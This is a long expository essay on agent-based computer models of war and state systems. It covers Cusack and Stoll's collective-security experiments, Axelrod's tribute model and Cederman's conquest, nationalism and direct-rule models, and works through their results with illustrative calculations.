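The benefit was much larger when there were many defenders. In Cusack and Stoll's statistical analysis, the predicted endurance rate rises from 40 per cent with no defenders to 63 per cent with 75. The first figure differs slightly from the observed 36.7 per cent because it comes from an equation fitted to all the runs. The increase averages about 0.3 percentage points per defender, so a state that adopts the policy alone can expect to change very little.

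Systems that endured kept an average of 68 of their 98 states, which is some evidence that they had reached a real balance. If the program had stopped them on the way to empire, many would probably have had only a few states left. The average isn't conclusive, because it could combine some nearly intact systems with others close to collapse.

### Why a few defenders might do harm

A small number of defenders lowered endurance slightly, so it did not rise steadily with their number. The dip may be due to chance, which could easily move a rate by a few percentage points with 324 runs per mix. But a hypothetical dispute shows how a few defenders could really lower endurance.

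Suppose an expected-utility state with a power of 12 considers attacking a neighbour with a power of 5. Each side's chance of winning is proportional to its power. The attacker would gain 2 units from victory or lose 2 from defeat, and would lose another 0.2 from fighting in either case.

- If nobody helps the target, the attacker wins 71 per cent of the time and expects to gain 0.62 units.
- If one defender with a power of 4 joins the target, the attacker's chance falls to 57 per cent and its expected gain to 0.09. It still attacks.
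- If two such defenders join, its chance falls to 48 per cent and it expects to lose 0.28 units. It stays at peace.

In this example, two defenders prevent the war, but a single defender only makes it larger. With one defender, the target is more likely to survive, but if the attacker wins, it can take reparations from both the target and the defender, and the defender is weaker when it is attacked later.

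The number of defenders in the world determines whether a target is more likely to have one defender beside it or several. Suppose the target has five neighbours besides the attacker, and only neighbours help. If a tenth of all states are defenders, the target has exactly one defending neighbour 33 per cent of the time and two or more 8 per cent. If 75 of the 98 states are defenders, the figures are about 1 and 99 per cent. Collective security could therefore do slight harm when few states practise it and a great deal of good when most do.

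### More defenders or fewer attackers?

Unlike the other states, Cusack and Stoll's defenders help victims and never attack, so each new defender also replaces a potential conqueror. A world with 75 defenders might endure because victims receive help, or because only 23 states would ever start a war.

The second effect could be large. If all states are equally strong and 75 of them never attack, EARTH draws a possible aggressor less than a quarter of the time. Unless it draws again after picking a state that never attacks, most iterations will pass without a dispute, and many more systems will last until the program stops.

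By a rough calculation, if 40 per cent of systems endure at the normal rate of disputes and the risk of collapse falls to a quarter of its normal level, about 80 per cent will endure. That is more than the 63 per cent in Cusack and Stoll's analysis, even though the calculation includes no help for victims. The 80 per cent figure is surely too high, because the remaining aggressors grow as they conquer and the program then draws them more often. But the calculation shows that the rise in endurance does not by itself prove that helping victims works.

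A control experiment could separate the two effects by replacing the defenders with pacifists, which never attack and never help anyone else. The difference between the two sets of runs would be the effect of the help. This would be worth knowing, especially because Cederman's models gave the opposite result for defensive alliances.

### Costs, errors and growth

Costly war preserved the system, presumably because a higher cost removes the least profitable attacks. In the example above, raising the cost from 0.2 to 0.3 would stop the attack on a target with one defender. This agrees with the game theorists' later finding that very destructive war can keep several kingdoms alive.

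Misjudging power made universal empire more likely. Defenders avoid one of the resulting mistakes because they do not compare the two sides before joining. In the invented dispute between Aster and Birch, a defender in Cedar's place would have joined Birch even while overrating Aster. But defenders cannot prevent the attacker from misjudging power, and they deter an attack only if the attacker sees how strong they are.

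Unequal growth also destroyed systems, and collective security has no direct remedy for it. If one state's power grows by 2 per cent per iteration while every other state's stays constant, that state can go from a tenth of the world's power to half in about 111 iterations without fighting anyone. A power balancer would have reason to act against such a state early, but a defender waits for it to attack, and by then all the other states together may be too weak to resist.

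The effects of reparations and of unequal power are harder to interpret, because each appears to help in one of Cusack and Stoll's two statistical analyses and to do harm in the other. Overlapping causes often produce such reversals in historical data, but the design here keeps the settings uncorrelated.

One possible explanation is that a setting can affect the endurance of systems and the survival of states differently. Suppose that 45 per cent of systems endure under low reparations, with 60 states each, and 40 per cent endure under high reparations, with 75 each, while every other system ends with a single state. More systems then endure under low reparations, but high reparations leave more states alive on average, about 31 against 28. The effects may also be weak or depend on the other settings. Either way, the experiments give no firm reason to expect that larger reparations or a more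 equal start would preserve a state system.

### Do defenders sacrifice themselves?

Realists object that a state which fights other states' wars will ruin itself. It loses power in each war and may lose territory, while a neighbour that stays out keeps its full strength and can attack it afterwards. Even if collective security protected the system, they argue, the states practising it would disappear first, and the system would then lose that protection.

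Cusack and Stoll's results seem to refute the claim that states die out if they help others. Defenders, which helped other states, survived 36 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for expected-utility states, which looked after themselves.

But if these percentages pool the states from all the runs, the comparison somewhat favors defenders. Most defenders lived in worlds with many other defenders, and those worlds endured more often, which helped all their states survive. For example, one world might have no defenders and an endurance rate of 0.40, while another has 75 defenders and a rate of 0.63. If every state in a surviving system has the same chance of being among the 68 left, whatever its policy, defenders survive 44 per cent of the time and other states only 31 per cent, because all the defenders live in the second world and most of the others live in the first.

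In this example, a defender is no safer than its neighbours in either world, yet the gap is 13 points, larger than the 8 points Cusack and Stoll observed. Even with the gap they observed, defenders could be slightly less safe than their neighbours. Finding out would require comparing the two kinds of state within the same run.

Defenders survived 36 per cent of the time, which counts against the extreme form of the objection, that they almost always ruin themselves. It remains uncertain whether a selfish state in a world full of defenders does even better, since it would be protected without having to defend others.

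### What the defenders never do

The program also omits several of the difficulties that realists see in collective security. Its defenders always know which state is the attacker, because the program has just chosen it. Real governments often dispute who started a war, and a state that strikes first may say that it was about to be attacked. If defenders mistake the attacker for the victim 20 per cent of the time, then on average eight out of ten equally strong defenders will help the victim and two will help the attacker. The victim's net advantage is then six defenders instead of ten. At an error rate of 50 per cent, the policy gives victims no net advantage on average.

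EARTH's defenders also never break their promise. In the earlier example with 75 defenders, a target had at least two of them beside it 99 per cent of the time. If each defender independently fails to appear half the time, the figure drops to 63 per cent. Real defenders may well fail together, since a government that expects others to stay at home has more reason to do the same. Hui describes conquerors in ancient China who split the coalitions against them, a tactic that cannot work on EARTH's defenders.

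Finally, a defender never takes over a weak neighbour, even when it is strong enough to do so at no risk, and it never agrees with another defender to divide a third state.

Niou and Ordeshook's *Realism Versus Neoliberalism* (1991) models a game in which states choose their own strategies instead of following programmed ones. It finds that collective security can be an equilibrium, meaning that no state gains by abandoning it alone. Collective security also has an advantage over the balance of power, which does not guarantee every country's safety and forces countries to watch their share of the world's resources. Because collective security keeps everyone's sovereignty safe, each country can try to become as rich as possible without worrying about who is gaining faster.

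This equilibrium, however, is not "strong", which in game theory means that a group of states may be able to profit by abandoning it together, as two defenders would if they agreed to divide a third. It is also not necessarily "perfect", meaning that a state might do better to break its promise once an attack has happened. Cusack and Stoll's program rules out both kinds of defection. Niou and Ordeshook argue that real states need institutions to make the equilibrium stable, particularly ones that help countries gain from economic cooperation.

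The results can change a lot when defenders decide for themselves whether to fight, as they do in *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos, 2026). The paper models a great power and any number of partners that together defend the status quo against one challenger. Each defender knows how much it would lose by fighting, but not how much the others would. Deterrence can weaken because partners leave the fighting to the great power, or because nobody is sure who will fight. Which problem arises depends on how far the great power dominates the coalition.

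When the great power has a stronger interest in fighting, deterrence improves, but its partners are also encouraged to do less. A larger coalition can strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on how dominant the great power is, and making the coalition more capable has the opposite effect to making it larger. The benefit of having more defenders in the 1994 experiments may therefore depend on the rule that defenders never free-ride.

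EARTH's rule of settling one dispute at a time favours collective security too, since defenders never have to choose between several victims.

EARTH's use of minimum winning coalitions may lead the experiments to underrate what defenders could achieve if they all joined in. Advocates of collective security want every peaceful state to confront an aggressor, so that the aggressor's position is hopeless from the start. If victims in EARTH stop asking for help once they have a bare majority, most defenders take no part in any given war. With odds proportional to power, a victim's coalition with 13 units of power wins only 52 per cent of the time against an attacker with 12, while a coalition with 60 would win 83 per cent of the time.

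## 1995: Axelrod's model of empires built on tribute

The defenders in Cusack and Stoll's experiments are programmed to help every victim. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist known for computer tournaments on cooperation, wanted simulated states to develop loyalties from their past dealings with one another, until a group of them might act as one. In *A Model for the Emergence of New Political Actors*, Axelrod (1995) pointed out that political scientists had no formal model of how a new actor emerges, since game theorists start from a fixed list of players. According to the *Tribute README* (Axelrod 1996), a first account of the model appeared in November 1993. The question was topical then because the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had recently broken up and western Europe was moving towards union.

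A program meant to produce new actors needs some way of recognising one. Axelrod set three tests, based largely on how governments recognise new states:

1. **Control over subordinates:** members rarely rebel and have no foreign policy of their own.
2. **Collective action:** the strong protect the weak, and members act together towards outsiders.
3. **Recognition:** outsiders treat the group as an actor.

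The early United States met all three. Axelrod modelled what he considered the more typical case, an empire whose core dominates its neighbours, as Rome and Moscow did.

### The rules

Ten actors sit in a circle, so each has two neighbours. Each starts with a random amount of wealth between 300 and 500, and wealth also serves as military strength. Every year the program activates three actors at random, one after another, and each may demand tribute.

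1. The active actor A gives each possible target T a score, (W_A − W_T)/W_A × min(W_T, 250), where W is wealth. The first factor measures how vulnerable the target is and the second how much it can pay. A picks the highest score, or makes no demand if every possible target is at least as strong as itself.
2. The target either pays 250, or all it has if that is less, or fights.
3. In a fight, each side loses a quarter of the other side's wealth. The target fights only if this costs it less than paying.
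4. After the three turns, every actor harvests 20 units of new wealth.

A typical run lasts 1,000 years.

Each actor also has a level of commitment to every other, which starts at zero and can reach 100 per cent. Commitment between two actors rises by 10 points when one pays tribute to the other or they fight on the same side, and falls by the same amount when they fight on opposite sides. In a war between two actors, a third joins the side to which it is more committed and contributes a percentage of its wealth equal to that commitment. If it is equally committed to both, it stays neutral. All actors know one another's wealth and commitments, so they compare whole alliances before making or answering a demand.

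Helpers must be contiguous, so actor 5 can make a demand on actor 8 only if 6 and 7 both join it, and actor 10 can help 8 only if 9 does too.

### Three demands on a weaker neighbour

Suppose an actor with 500 units repeatedly demands tribute from a neighbour with 300. Neither has allies, and the example leaves out the harvest.

| Demand | Wealth before | Cost of paying | Cost of fighting | Target's choice | Wealth after |
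|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 and 300 | 250 | 125 | Fights | 425 and 175 |
| Second | 425 and 175 | 175 | 106 | Fights | 381 and 69 |
| Third | 381 and 69 | 69 | 69 | Pays | 450 and 0 |

By the third demand, the target would lose everything it has whether it paid or fought. In Axelrod's program, *Tribute40.p* on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site, a target pays when the costs are equal. The demander finishes with 450 units, 50 fewer than it started with, and has gained only a 10-point commitment from a neighbour with nothing left.

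A target without allies pays only if the demander has at least 1,000 units of wealth or at least four times the target's wealth. All ten actors start with between 300 and 500 units, so none meets either condition and the first demands always lead to war. This helps explain why Axelrod's first run opened with a burst of fighting.

The active actor does not consider whether the target would rather fight than pay. When Axelrod gave one actor a rule that did consider this, that actor did much better than the others. In a review of *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the 1997 book that reprints the paper, Binmore objected to Axelrod's general habit of running simulations before seeing what theory could do. The objection has some force here, since a line of algebra shows when a lone target will pay, but it would be much harder to work out on paper what ten actors with shifting alliances do over 1,000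 years.

### How clusters form

The first run shows how an alliance can grow out of extortion. In year 9, actor 5 demanded tribute from actor 4, which fought and lost more than its attacker. A year later, actor 4 paid, and the two became 10 per cent committed to each other. With actor 4's support, actor 5 could reach actor 3, which also paid. In year 14, actors 3 and 4 fought beside actor 5 against actor 2.

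Wars then deepen the divisions, because each one strengthens commitments within each side and weakens commitments between the sides. Axelrod calls a set of actors a cluster if all of them are at least 50 per cent committed to one another. In year 25 of the second run, the only commitments were weak ones between near neighbours. By year 45 some wars involved all ten actors, and by year 50 the circle had split into two clusters with no commitments between them.

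The strongest member of a cluster usually collects tribute from the others. Because it picks whichever target is most lucrative at the time, its demands tend to rotate, which keeps any one member from growing strong. Sometimes a member avoids these demands long enough to start collecting tribute itself. In the third run, actor 5 grew rich this way alongside actor 7, the leader of its cluster. Smaller members can also fight one another. Their leader could usually prevent this by taking sides, but it stays neutral if it is equally committed to both.

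### Five runs

Axelrod ran the model five times with the same settings and got very different histories. The first run had three wealthy actors. Its fighting died down, but in the last century a series of wars destroyed over three-quarters of the world's wealth. The second had four wealthy actors, no wars after year 200 and steady growth. The third had two wealthy actors and several moderate declines. The other two runs differed again.

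Fourteen of the fifty actors finished with more than 10,000 units, Axelrod's threshold for success. The threshold is modest, since an actor left in peace for 1,000 years would have harvested 20,000. Half of the fourteen had started with less than average wealth, and Axelrod concluded that initial wealth does not predict success. But starting wealth could differ by at most 200 units, or ten years' harvest, so the runs provide little evidence about the effect of a much larger head start.

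Five runs are also too few to show how common collapse is, since the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 to about 72 per cent. More runs would have taken little computing time, at 23 seconds each on a Macintosh, but the analysis could take weeks. Axelrod also tried runs of up to 10,000 years, in which large wars kept recurring and strong actors kept rising and falling, so the late collapse in the first run was probably not a fluke.

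### How clients ruin their patron

That collapse began in year 911, when actor 10 made a demand on actor 9 and the whole circle went to war, with actors 5 to 9 on one side and the rest on the other. Actor 5, the strongest in the world, was only 10 per cent committed to 9, but it joined 9's side because it had no commitment to 10. It lost little. Later that year 9 attacked 10, and this time 5 contributed 20 per cent of its wealth. Five more wars with the same sides followed between 915 and 918. Each war raised the commitments within each side, so the actors put more into the next one and lost more. Actor 5's wealth fell sharply, as did that of actors 2 and 4, the largest on the other side.

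Such losses build up quickly. By a rough calculation, an actor whose commitment rises from 10 to 70 per cent over seven evenly matched wars loses 2.5 per cent of its wealth in the first war, 17.5 per cent in the last and about 53 per cent in all.

Axelrod compares this with "imperial overstretch", the historian Paul Kennedy's term for the excessive commitments that great powers take on. In the model it happens partly because a target counts only its own losses when it decides whether to fight. For example, an actor with 2,000 units might make a demand on a client with 400. Alone, the client would lose everything in a fight, so it would pay 250. If it has a patron with 6,000 units and a 10 per cent commitment, the patron adds 600 to the defence. The attacker still does 500 units of damage, but the client bears only 200 of it. The client therefore fights, because that leaves it 50 units better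 off than paying, even though its patron loses the other 300.

The patron cannot refuse to join its client's wars, because its commitment is a fixed rule. A real government might abandon a client that started expensive wars, so the model probably understates how much choice a great power has.

### Consolidation without annexation

In Axelrod's model, unlike EARTH, no territory changes hands, so a run that starts with ten actors also ends with ten. Consolidation instead means that weak actors remain separate but pay tribute to a stronger one and fight in its wars.

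A count of surviving states does not show this. Suppose four actors each hold 22 per cent of the world's wealth, the other six hold 2 per cent each, and the ten form two clusters of equal wealth. The count is still ten, but the effective number of states is about 5.1 if each actor counts separately and 2 if each cluster counts as one actor.

Subordination is also easier to reverse than annexation. In the fair-odds illustration a defeated state is gone for good, but an actor in Axelrod's model that loses everything has 20 units again after the next harvest. When an empire fails, its former subordinates remain separate actors. In models where conquest redraws borders, such as Cederman's, provinces have to break away before they can act separately.

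Axelrod judged that the clusters largely passed his three tests. No member of a cluster ever fought its strongest member, although the rules allowed several to combine against it. The strongest member's control lapsed only rarely, when weaker members dragged it into wars. Members also protected one another and acted together towards outsiders. The evidence that outsiders recognised the clusters is weaker, because the rules require all actors to take existing commitments into account, so outsiders could hardly have failed to notice a cluster.

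### Reach and numbers

Axelrod's result depends on who can reach whom. When he let every actor make demands on every other, as if all had sea power, a single powerful actor tended to dominate. He expected a two-dimensional map to produce less dominance than this but more than the circle.

Minta Gómez (2024), in *Complex Behaviors in Artificial Societies*, a physics thesis, tested both arrangements with 100 actors, 33 of them active each year, in 50 runs of 1,000 years. In the square-grid run whose alliances the thesis maps, the actors had split into two separate clusters by year 100, so the two-cluster pattern can appear without Axelrod's circle. In about 86 per cent of all fights, the attacker and its target were at least 50 per cent committed to each other. Axelrod had seen such civil wars too, but this figure makes control over subordinates look less complete than his first test suggests.

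When everyone could reach everyone, no lasting leader emerged in the thesis's simulations, contrary to Axelrod's sea-power result. Wealth was somewhat more equal than on the grid. The Gini index, which is 0 when all have the same and close to 1 when one actor has everything, was 0.72 instead of 0.86. But constant fighting kept average total wealth at about 1,900 units, compared with 270,000 on the grid. With only 19 units per actor, roughly one harvest, nobody could build up a lead. The larger number of actors may explain the disagreement with Axelrod, but the two programs also differ. Running the newer one with only ten actors would help show whether the number of actors is responsible.

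Minta Gómez also varied the harvest, in a simplified version of the grid model. With no harvest, one or at most two actors ended up with all the wealth. With a harvest of 100 or more, wealth became much more equal. A likely reason is that tribute is limited to 33 demands a year, which can move at most 8,250 units, while a harvest of 100 gives the 100 actors 10,000 in total, so even regular victims can recover. In Axelrod's original settings, three demands a year can move 750 units and the total harvest is only 200. His empires therefore depend on an economy that grows slowly compared with the tribute the strong can take.

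### Tribute among real countries

*Countries as Agents in a Global-Scale Computational Model* (Walbert, Caton and Norgaard, 2018) replaced the circle with real countries and their formal defence agreements. It started the model from the world of 1945, 1960, 1980 or 2007, measured wealth by steel production, and made tribute a percentage of the target's wealth instead of a fixed sum.

After an initial period of war, these worlds usually settled down, often with one dominant country and sometimes with the United States and Russia opposing each other. A large initial lead in wealth mattered more than in Axelrod's runs. In runs starting from 1945, when the United States was far richer than any other country, it expanded under every setting. In runs starting from 1980, an alliance of the United States and Japan could defeat Russia, the richest country by this measure, when Russia demanded too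 much.

The three researchers suggest that their worlds settled because alliances stayed fixed and tribute ties were permanent. If so, the turbulence in Axelrod's model comes from commitments that keep changing. But the researchers also changed the rules so that once a country has paid tribute to another, neither ever targets the other again, and that change would bring peace by itself.

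## 1994–2005: Cederman's models of states that grow by conquest

In Axelrod's tribute model, empires form but borders never move. The political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman wanted borders to emerge from the simulation. The first version of his model appeared in a 1994 article, *Emergent Polarity*, and Cederman (1997) built a wider theory on it in *Emergent Actors in World Politics*. He started with hundreds of tiny states and asked how many great powers would grow out of them, whereas most balance-of-power theorists start with a handful of great powers and ask whether they will survive. When competition was fierce, sometimes only one great power emerged. Defensive alliances and an advantage for defenders made this outcome more likely, although realists expect both to preserve a balance.

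### Predators, satisfied states and the rules of conquest

In a 2001 review of the book, Lazer describes a grid of 20 by 20 squares, each of which starts as an independent state. Some states are predators, and the others are content with the status quo. Every state receives a random amount of resources each round. A predator attacks a neighbour when its total resources exceed the neighbour's by a set ratio, and it conquers the neighbour if it also has a large enough advantage where they fight.

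Around 2000 Cederman rewrote the program. The new versions belong to a family of models called Geosim, and in them every state is a potential predator. Cederman (2001) set out one version in full in *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size*, a draft of an article from 2003. Its states repeat these steps:

1. The capital collects income. Each square yields 10 units, but the capital receives only 6 from a province three steps away and about 2 from one five or more steps away.
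2. The state assigns forces to its borders. It spreads 15 per cent of them evenly and concentrates the rest on neighbours that are fighting it.
3. If all its borders are quiet, it picks one neighbour at random and considers an attack. A state under attack always fights back.
4. A battle ends in victory or stalemate, or continues into the next round.
5. The winner takes the single square in dispute. If that square is a capital, the whole enemy state collapses.

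The probability of an attack depends on r, the attacker's force on the shared border divided by the defender's:

p = 1 / (1 + (2.2/r)^50)

The probability of winning a round of battle has the same form, but with an exponent of 10 instead of 50, so luck matters more in battle than in the decision to fight.

| Attacker's advantage (r) | Chance that it attacks | Chance that it wins the round |
|---|---|---|
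| 1.5 | Almost none | 2% |
| 2.0 | 1% | 28% |
| 2.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.4 | 99% | 70% |
| 3.0| Almost certain | 96% |

Weak states often win under the fair-odds rule, but here a weaker state almost never attacks and would almost never win. Fighting can therefore stop while many states remain, once every state is less than about twice as strong as each of its neighbours. Cederman calls this condition meta-stable. It can last a long time, but a change in technology or an unlikely attack can end it.

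In another version, described in *Modeling the Co-Evolution of States and Nations*, Cederman adds secession. Conquered provinces keep some resources of their own and may rebel when the capital is busy on other fronts. A province that wins becomes independent, while one that loses stays in the state without further penalty. Provinces also become independent if an enemy's advance cuts them off from their capital.

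### How protection can help a conqueror

Defensive alliances and strong defences slow down every predator in the 1997 model. Lazer explains that they also stop potential rivals from growing, so the first predator to reach a critical mass has no serious competitor. Lazer doesn't report how often the runs ended with one, two or more great powers, so we can't tell from this account how large the effect is.

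To see how the mechanism can work, suppose that 20 predators have yet to make their first conquest, and that a predator needs ten more rounds after its first conquest to become too strong for any other state to stop.

- When attack is easy, each waiting predator might have a 10 per cent chance of success per round. During those ten rounds, about 12 of the other 19 will make a first conquest too, and they can then hold one another in check.
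- When attack is hard, the chance might be 0.1 per cent. There is then an 83 per cent chance that no rival appears in time, and the first conqueror meets only small states.

This result depends on protection hindering the first conquest more than later ones. If strong defences also slowed the leader's growth a hundredfold, the leader would need 1,000 rounds, and about 12 rivals would again have time to appear.

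When states attack only if they outweigh a neighbour by a set ratio, raising that ratio restrains small states more than large ones. If the required advantage rises from 2 to 3, a one-square state needs a far luckier harvest before it can attack an equal. A state of ten squares is unaffected because it already outweighs each one-square neighbour by about ten to one.

Alliances can have the same flaw. Suppose three small states, each with a strength of 1, always fight together, and a predator attacks only if it is at least 2.2 times as strong as its opponents. A predator with a strength of 5 is only 1.7 times as strong as the alliance and does not attack, but one with a strength of 8 is 2.7 times as strong and does. The alliance stops the weaker predator, which might have grown into a rival of the stronger one, but does not stop the stronger one.

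An alliance that kept adding members as the threat grew would not have this weakness. In EARTH, a victim looks for allies until its side appears stronger than the attacker's, which might partly explain why large numbers of defenders raised endurance in Cusack and Stoll's experiments. The two results may not conflict, since a fixed group of allies protects its members differently than an expanding coalition does.

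Lazer considers the finding a strong criticism of Waltz and his followers. It is a weaker criticism of realists such as Gilpin, who already saw world politics as a hierarchy in which great powers fight over who sets the rules.

### Where the result may not apply

Lazer doubts that the finding holds in a world that already consists of great powers, like the Europe of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries that realists usually have in mind. One test would be to check whether strong defences still did harm in only those runs where a few great powers emerged. In the calculation above, strong defences do harm only by preventing rivals from growing. Once several large states exist, defences can no longer do that harm and might keep each state safe.

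The main model also omits natural and human limits to expansion. Lazer gives the formation of Germany and Italy as cases where such limits clearly mattered. Cederman tried a variant in which large states extract fewer resources per unit of size than small ones, but it includes neither physical nor ethnic geography. A falling yield restrains every empire in the same way wherever it is, whereas a mountain range stops a particular empire at a particular place and may allow a rival to grow behind it.

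Another objection is that a large state's strength hardly varies, because it adds up the random harvests of many squares and good and bad luck tend to cancel out. Suppose each square's harvest can be anything from 0 to 2 with equal probability, and states cannot save. If two neighbours have one square each, the first is more than 2.2 times as strong as the second in 23 per cent of rounds. If they have 25 squares each, this happens less than once in 100,000 rounds. Two large predators can therefore stay at peace for a very long time simply because of how the program adds up resources. Lazer points out that real states may or may not work this way, and that it is unclear whether the assumption affects the main result.

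The later versions avoid this difficulty because every square yields a fixed amount, and chance affects decisions and battles instead. Cederman himself warns in his book against "exaggerated confidence in the robustness of the results" (quoted by Lazer).

The overconfidence model that Cederman later wrote with Johnson and Weidmann was tested much more broadly. Johnson and colleagues tried every combination of three grid sizes, two kinds of map edge, three starting numbers of states, three levels of decisiveness in war and three spreads of confidence. They ran each of the 162 combinations 50 times. A single state was still the usual outcome, so consolidation in that model does not depend on a particular choice of grid. But the model has no defensive alliances, so it can't be used to test what Cederman found about them in 1997.

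### How one war leads to another

The rule for assigning forces links all the wars in a region, even without alliances. Consider a state with 50 units that it can move between borders, ignoring the small share that it spreads evenly. When it is at peace, it can meet any single attacker with all 50, so a neighbour with 30 units leaves it alone. Now suppose two other neighbours, with 90 units between them, attack it. The rule divides forces in proportion to the strength of each opponent, so the state can set aside only

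50 × 30/(90 + 30) = 12.5

units against the neighbour with 30. That neighbour now has an advantage of 2.4 and will almost certainly attack if it considers doing so, although its own strength has not changed.

Conquest also spreads war by changing every nearby state's chances of winning, because the winner gains income and the loser's remaining provinces become easier to take. The attacks stop only when the remaining states are again strong enough to deter one another, or when distance makes further gains too small to justify another attack.

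In the 2001 draft, the process starts with a new military technology that lowers a state's attack threshold by 10 per cent, from 2.2 to about 2, and makes victory easier to the same extent. Each state has a one-in-a-thousand chance of adopting it in each step. Adopting it can make a state much more likely to attack. A state with an advantage of 2.1 would attack about 9 per cent of the time with the old technology and 95 per cent with the new.

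In one such world that Cederman follows, the initial 900 one-square states have become 66 larger ones by step 500, when the technology begins to spread. By step 760 several states have adopted it, but no border has moved. At step 770 a war begins that destroys two states, one without the technology that was surrounded by adopters, and one of those adopters. Some large states without the technology join in and gain land as well. That war stays local, but others follow, and at step 10,000 only six states remain.

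In the published version, *Modeling the size of wars* (Cederman 2003), technology lets a capital tax land and use force further away. The effect on conquest can be similar. For example, under the income rule from the 2001 draft, with distance counted in steps along the grid, a compact state that extends three steps from its capital has 25 squares and an income of about 201. One that extends six steps has 85 squares but an income of only about 329. The larger state has more than three times the land but is only 1.6 times as strong, so it is unlikely to attack.

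If better roads double the distance at which income falls off, the two states earn about 250 and 730. Distance no longer protects the smaller state, so the larger one, now 2.9 times as strong, will attack even though both have the same technology.

### The sizes of wars

About twenty wars broke out in the run that ended with six states. The two largest accounted for 70 per cent of the fighting, measured by how many pairs of states were at war and for how long.

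Real wars are also very uneven. In 1948 Lewis Richardson, an English physicist, showed that their sizes roughly follow a power law, in which every tenfold increase in size makes wars rarer by the same factor. For 97 wars between states from 1820 to 1997, Cederman (2008) gives this line in *Toward a non-equilibrium approach to political violence*:

log P = 1.27 − 0.41 log s

Here P is the share of wars with more than s casualties. Each tenfold increase in s divides P by about 2.6, since 10^0.41 is about 2.6. By this formula, 6 per cent of wars exceed a million casualties and 2.5 per cent, or two or three of the 97 wars, exceed ten million. Only the two world wars approached or passed that size.

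A power law matters for theories of war because it suggests that large and small wars have the same kind of cause. Cederman's explanation is self-organized criticality, in which pressure builds slowly and is released in bursts of all sizes. The usual example is a sandpile, where grains falling at a steady rate cause many small slides and occasionally a huge one. In the simulation, the spread of technology corresponds to the falling sand, and the attack threshold corresponds to the friction that holds the pile together.

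Cederman ran the 66-state world 30 times for each of three sizes of technological shock. All three produced roughly straight lines on the logarithmic graph, except among the largest wars, which the size of the map limited. The slopes differed, so that a war ten times as large was 5.6 times rarer with shocks of 5 per cent but 2.6 times rarer with shocks of 15 per cent, the same as in the real data.

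That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a different shock would have given a different slope, and nobody has measured the real shock. The draft also counts fighting by pairs of states and rounds instead of casualties. The straight line itself is the more interesting result, but Cederman reports that the calibration was difficult, since the world had to "simmer" without "boiling over" into permanent war. A system with true self-organized criticality should reach this condition without careful adjustment.

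Cederman's 2008 lecture shows a run of the later version with 218 wars, in which wars ten times as large were about 4.4 times rarer. Very large wars were scarcer in this run than in the data for 1820–1997. The run is closer to the wars of the great powers before the French Revolution, where the factor is about 4.9, than to those after 1789, where it is about 2.5. Cederman proposes that nationalism caused the historical change, because it allowed states to extract more from their people and made them readier to take risks. The model has no nationalism, so it would make sense for its wars to resemble the earlier ones, but a single run cannot establish this.

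### Nations and democracies

Cederman used his model of states and nations to test the effect of nationalism. Its map has 225 squares, each with a cultural identity as well as an owner. For the first 500 steps, states fight over territory as before, and seven states remain at the end of this period in the run the paper describes. When Cederman left nationalism out, all seven survived to step 1,500.

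In the run with nationalism, by contrast, groups of culturally similar squares began to form nations after step 500, and some of these nations crossed borders. A national movement attacks when it has an advantage of only 1.5, and its members must help one another in any war with outsiders. One state went to war to free members of its nation in a neighbouring state, who were rebelling against their own capital. The fighting spread to a third state, and as the first state weakened on all its borders, its other neighbours attacked it too. By step 1,500 only four states were left.

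The number of states fell even though nationalism gave provinces a reason to secede. In the simulation run, one province that seceded soon joined the neighbouring state of its own nation. Secession offsets consolidation only if the new states last, and here the wars it caused also destroyed existing states.

Over several runs, Cederman found that the change was usually less violent if states had assimilated their provinces before nationalism began. Even then, several states with a common identity sometimes united into one, which upset the balance of power and led to much larger wars.

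Cederman and Gleditsch (2004), in *Conquest and regime change*, used a model of conquest to study how democracy spread from a few states to about half of all states. In the model, whether a state becomes democratic or stops being so depends on the share of democracies around it. The relation is S-shaped, so moving from no democratic neighbours to a few has little effect, while a change near the middle of the range has a large one. The simulations produced a realistic spread of democracy only when they included regime change and collective security as well as conquest.

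In the 1997 model, defensive alliances made it easier for one predator to take over, whereas in the 2004 model, collective security helps democracies spread. Both results could hold, because the number of states that survive is a separate outcome from the share of survivors that are democratic.

### From indirect to direct rule

The states in Geosim, like those in EARTH, have only two levels. Medieval kings, by contrast, governed much of their land through lords, who raised taxes themselves and passed part of the money on to the king. Cederman and Girardin built a model called OrgForms to explain how modern states replaced this indirect rule with direct rule by the capital's own officials.

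Cederman and Girardin prove that direct rule always brings in more than indirect rule when income falls off with distance at a constant rate, provided the state extends more than one step from its capital. Under indirect rule, each level keeps a share of the taxes. In a state of five squares in a row, with the capital on the fourth, a tax rate of one half and a further loss of a fifth for every step of distance, the capital gets about 1.9 units if it taxes every square directly. It gets about 1.5 if the second square collects taxes from its two neighbours and passes on a share. If income had fallen off with distance at a constant rate in medieval Europe, rulers would have had no financial reason to rely on lords.

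The answer changes if a capital can tax without loss up to a certain distance but cannot tax at all beyond it.

- If it can reach one step, direct rule brings in 0.5 units from each side, however much land lies beyond. A chain of lords, each taxing the next at one half, brings in 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which approaches 1.
- If it can reach three steps, direct rule over a large territory brings in 1.5 units from each side, more than any chain of lords could.

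When transport is poor, small states do best with direct rule and large ones need lords, but large states can do without lords as transport improves. This fits the medieval mixture of big feudal kingdoms and small city-states that ruled themselves directly.

The full simulation starts with 200 states on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. A conqueror absorbs a defeated state, including any lords below its ruler, and attaches it wherever it will yield the most tax. Repeated conquest therefore creates deep hierarchies. A capital can also bypass a lord and take over the provinces below if it is strong enough and would gain income. During the first 1,000 steps, the distance at which a capital can collect half of the possible income rises from 3 to 10 squares, and income falls less abruptly with distance.

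In one run, the deepest hierarchy reached 11 levels, then collapsed around step 600. Cederman and Girardin repeated the experiment from 30 different starting maps. Indirect rule spread quickly each time, peaked shortly after step 100 and had disappeared by about step 1,000, apart from brief returns after new conquests. When they replaced the abrupt drop with a steady decline over distance, indirect rule never covered more than a quarter of the map. In a third set of runs, they kept the reach at 3 squares but made the drop gentler, and the change to direct rule came more suddenly.

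Better transport is enough to produce the shift to direct rule in OrgForms, though real rulers might have had other reasons for it. Lords never break away in the model, so the experiments do not show whether direct rule makes large states more durable. Counting independent states would also miss much of the consolidation, which happens in two stages. A conquered state first loses its independence but keeps some power as a lord with its own income and provinces. It loses that power only if the capital later bypasses it and rules those provinces directly.

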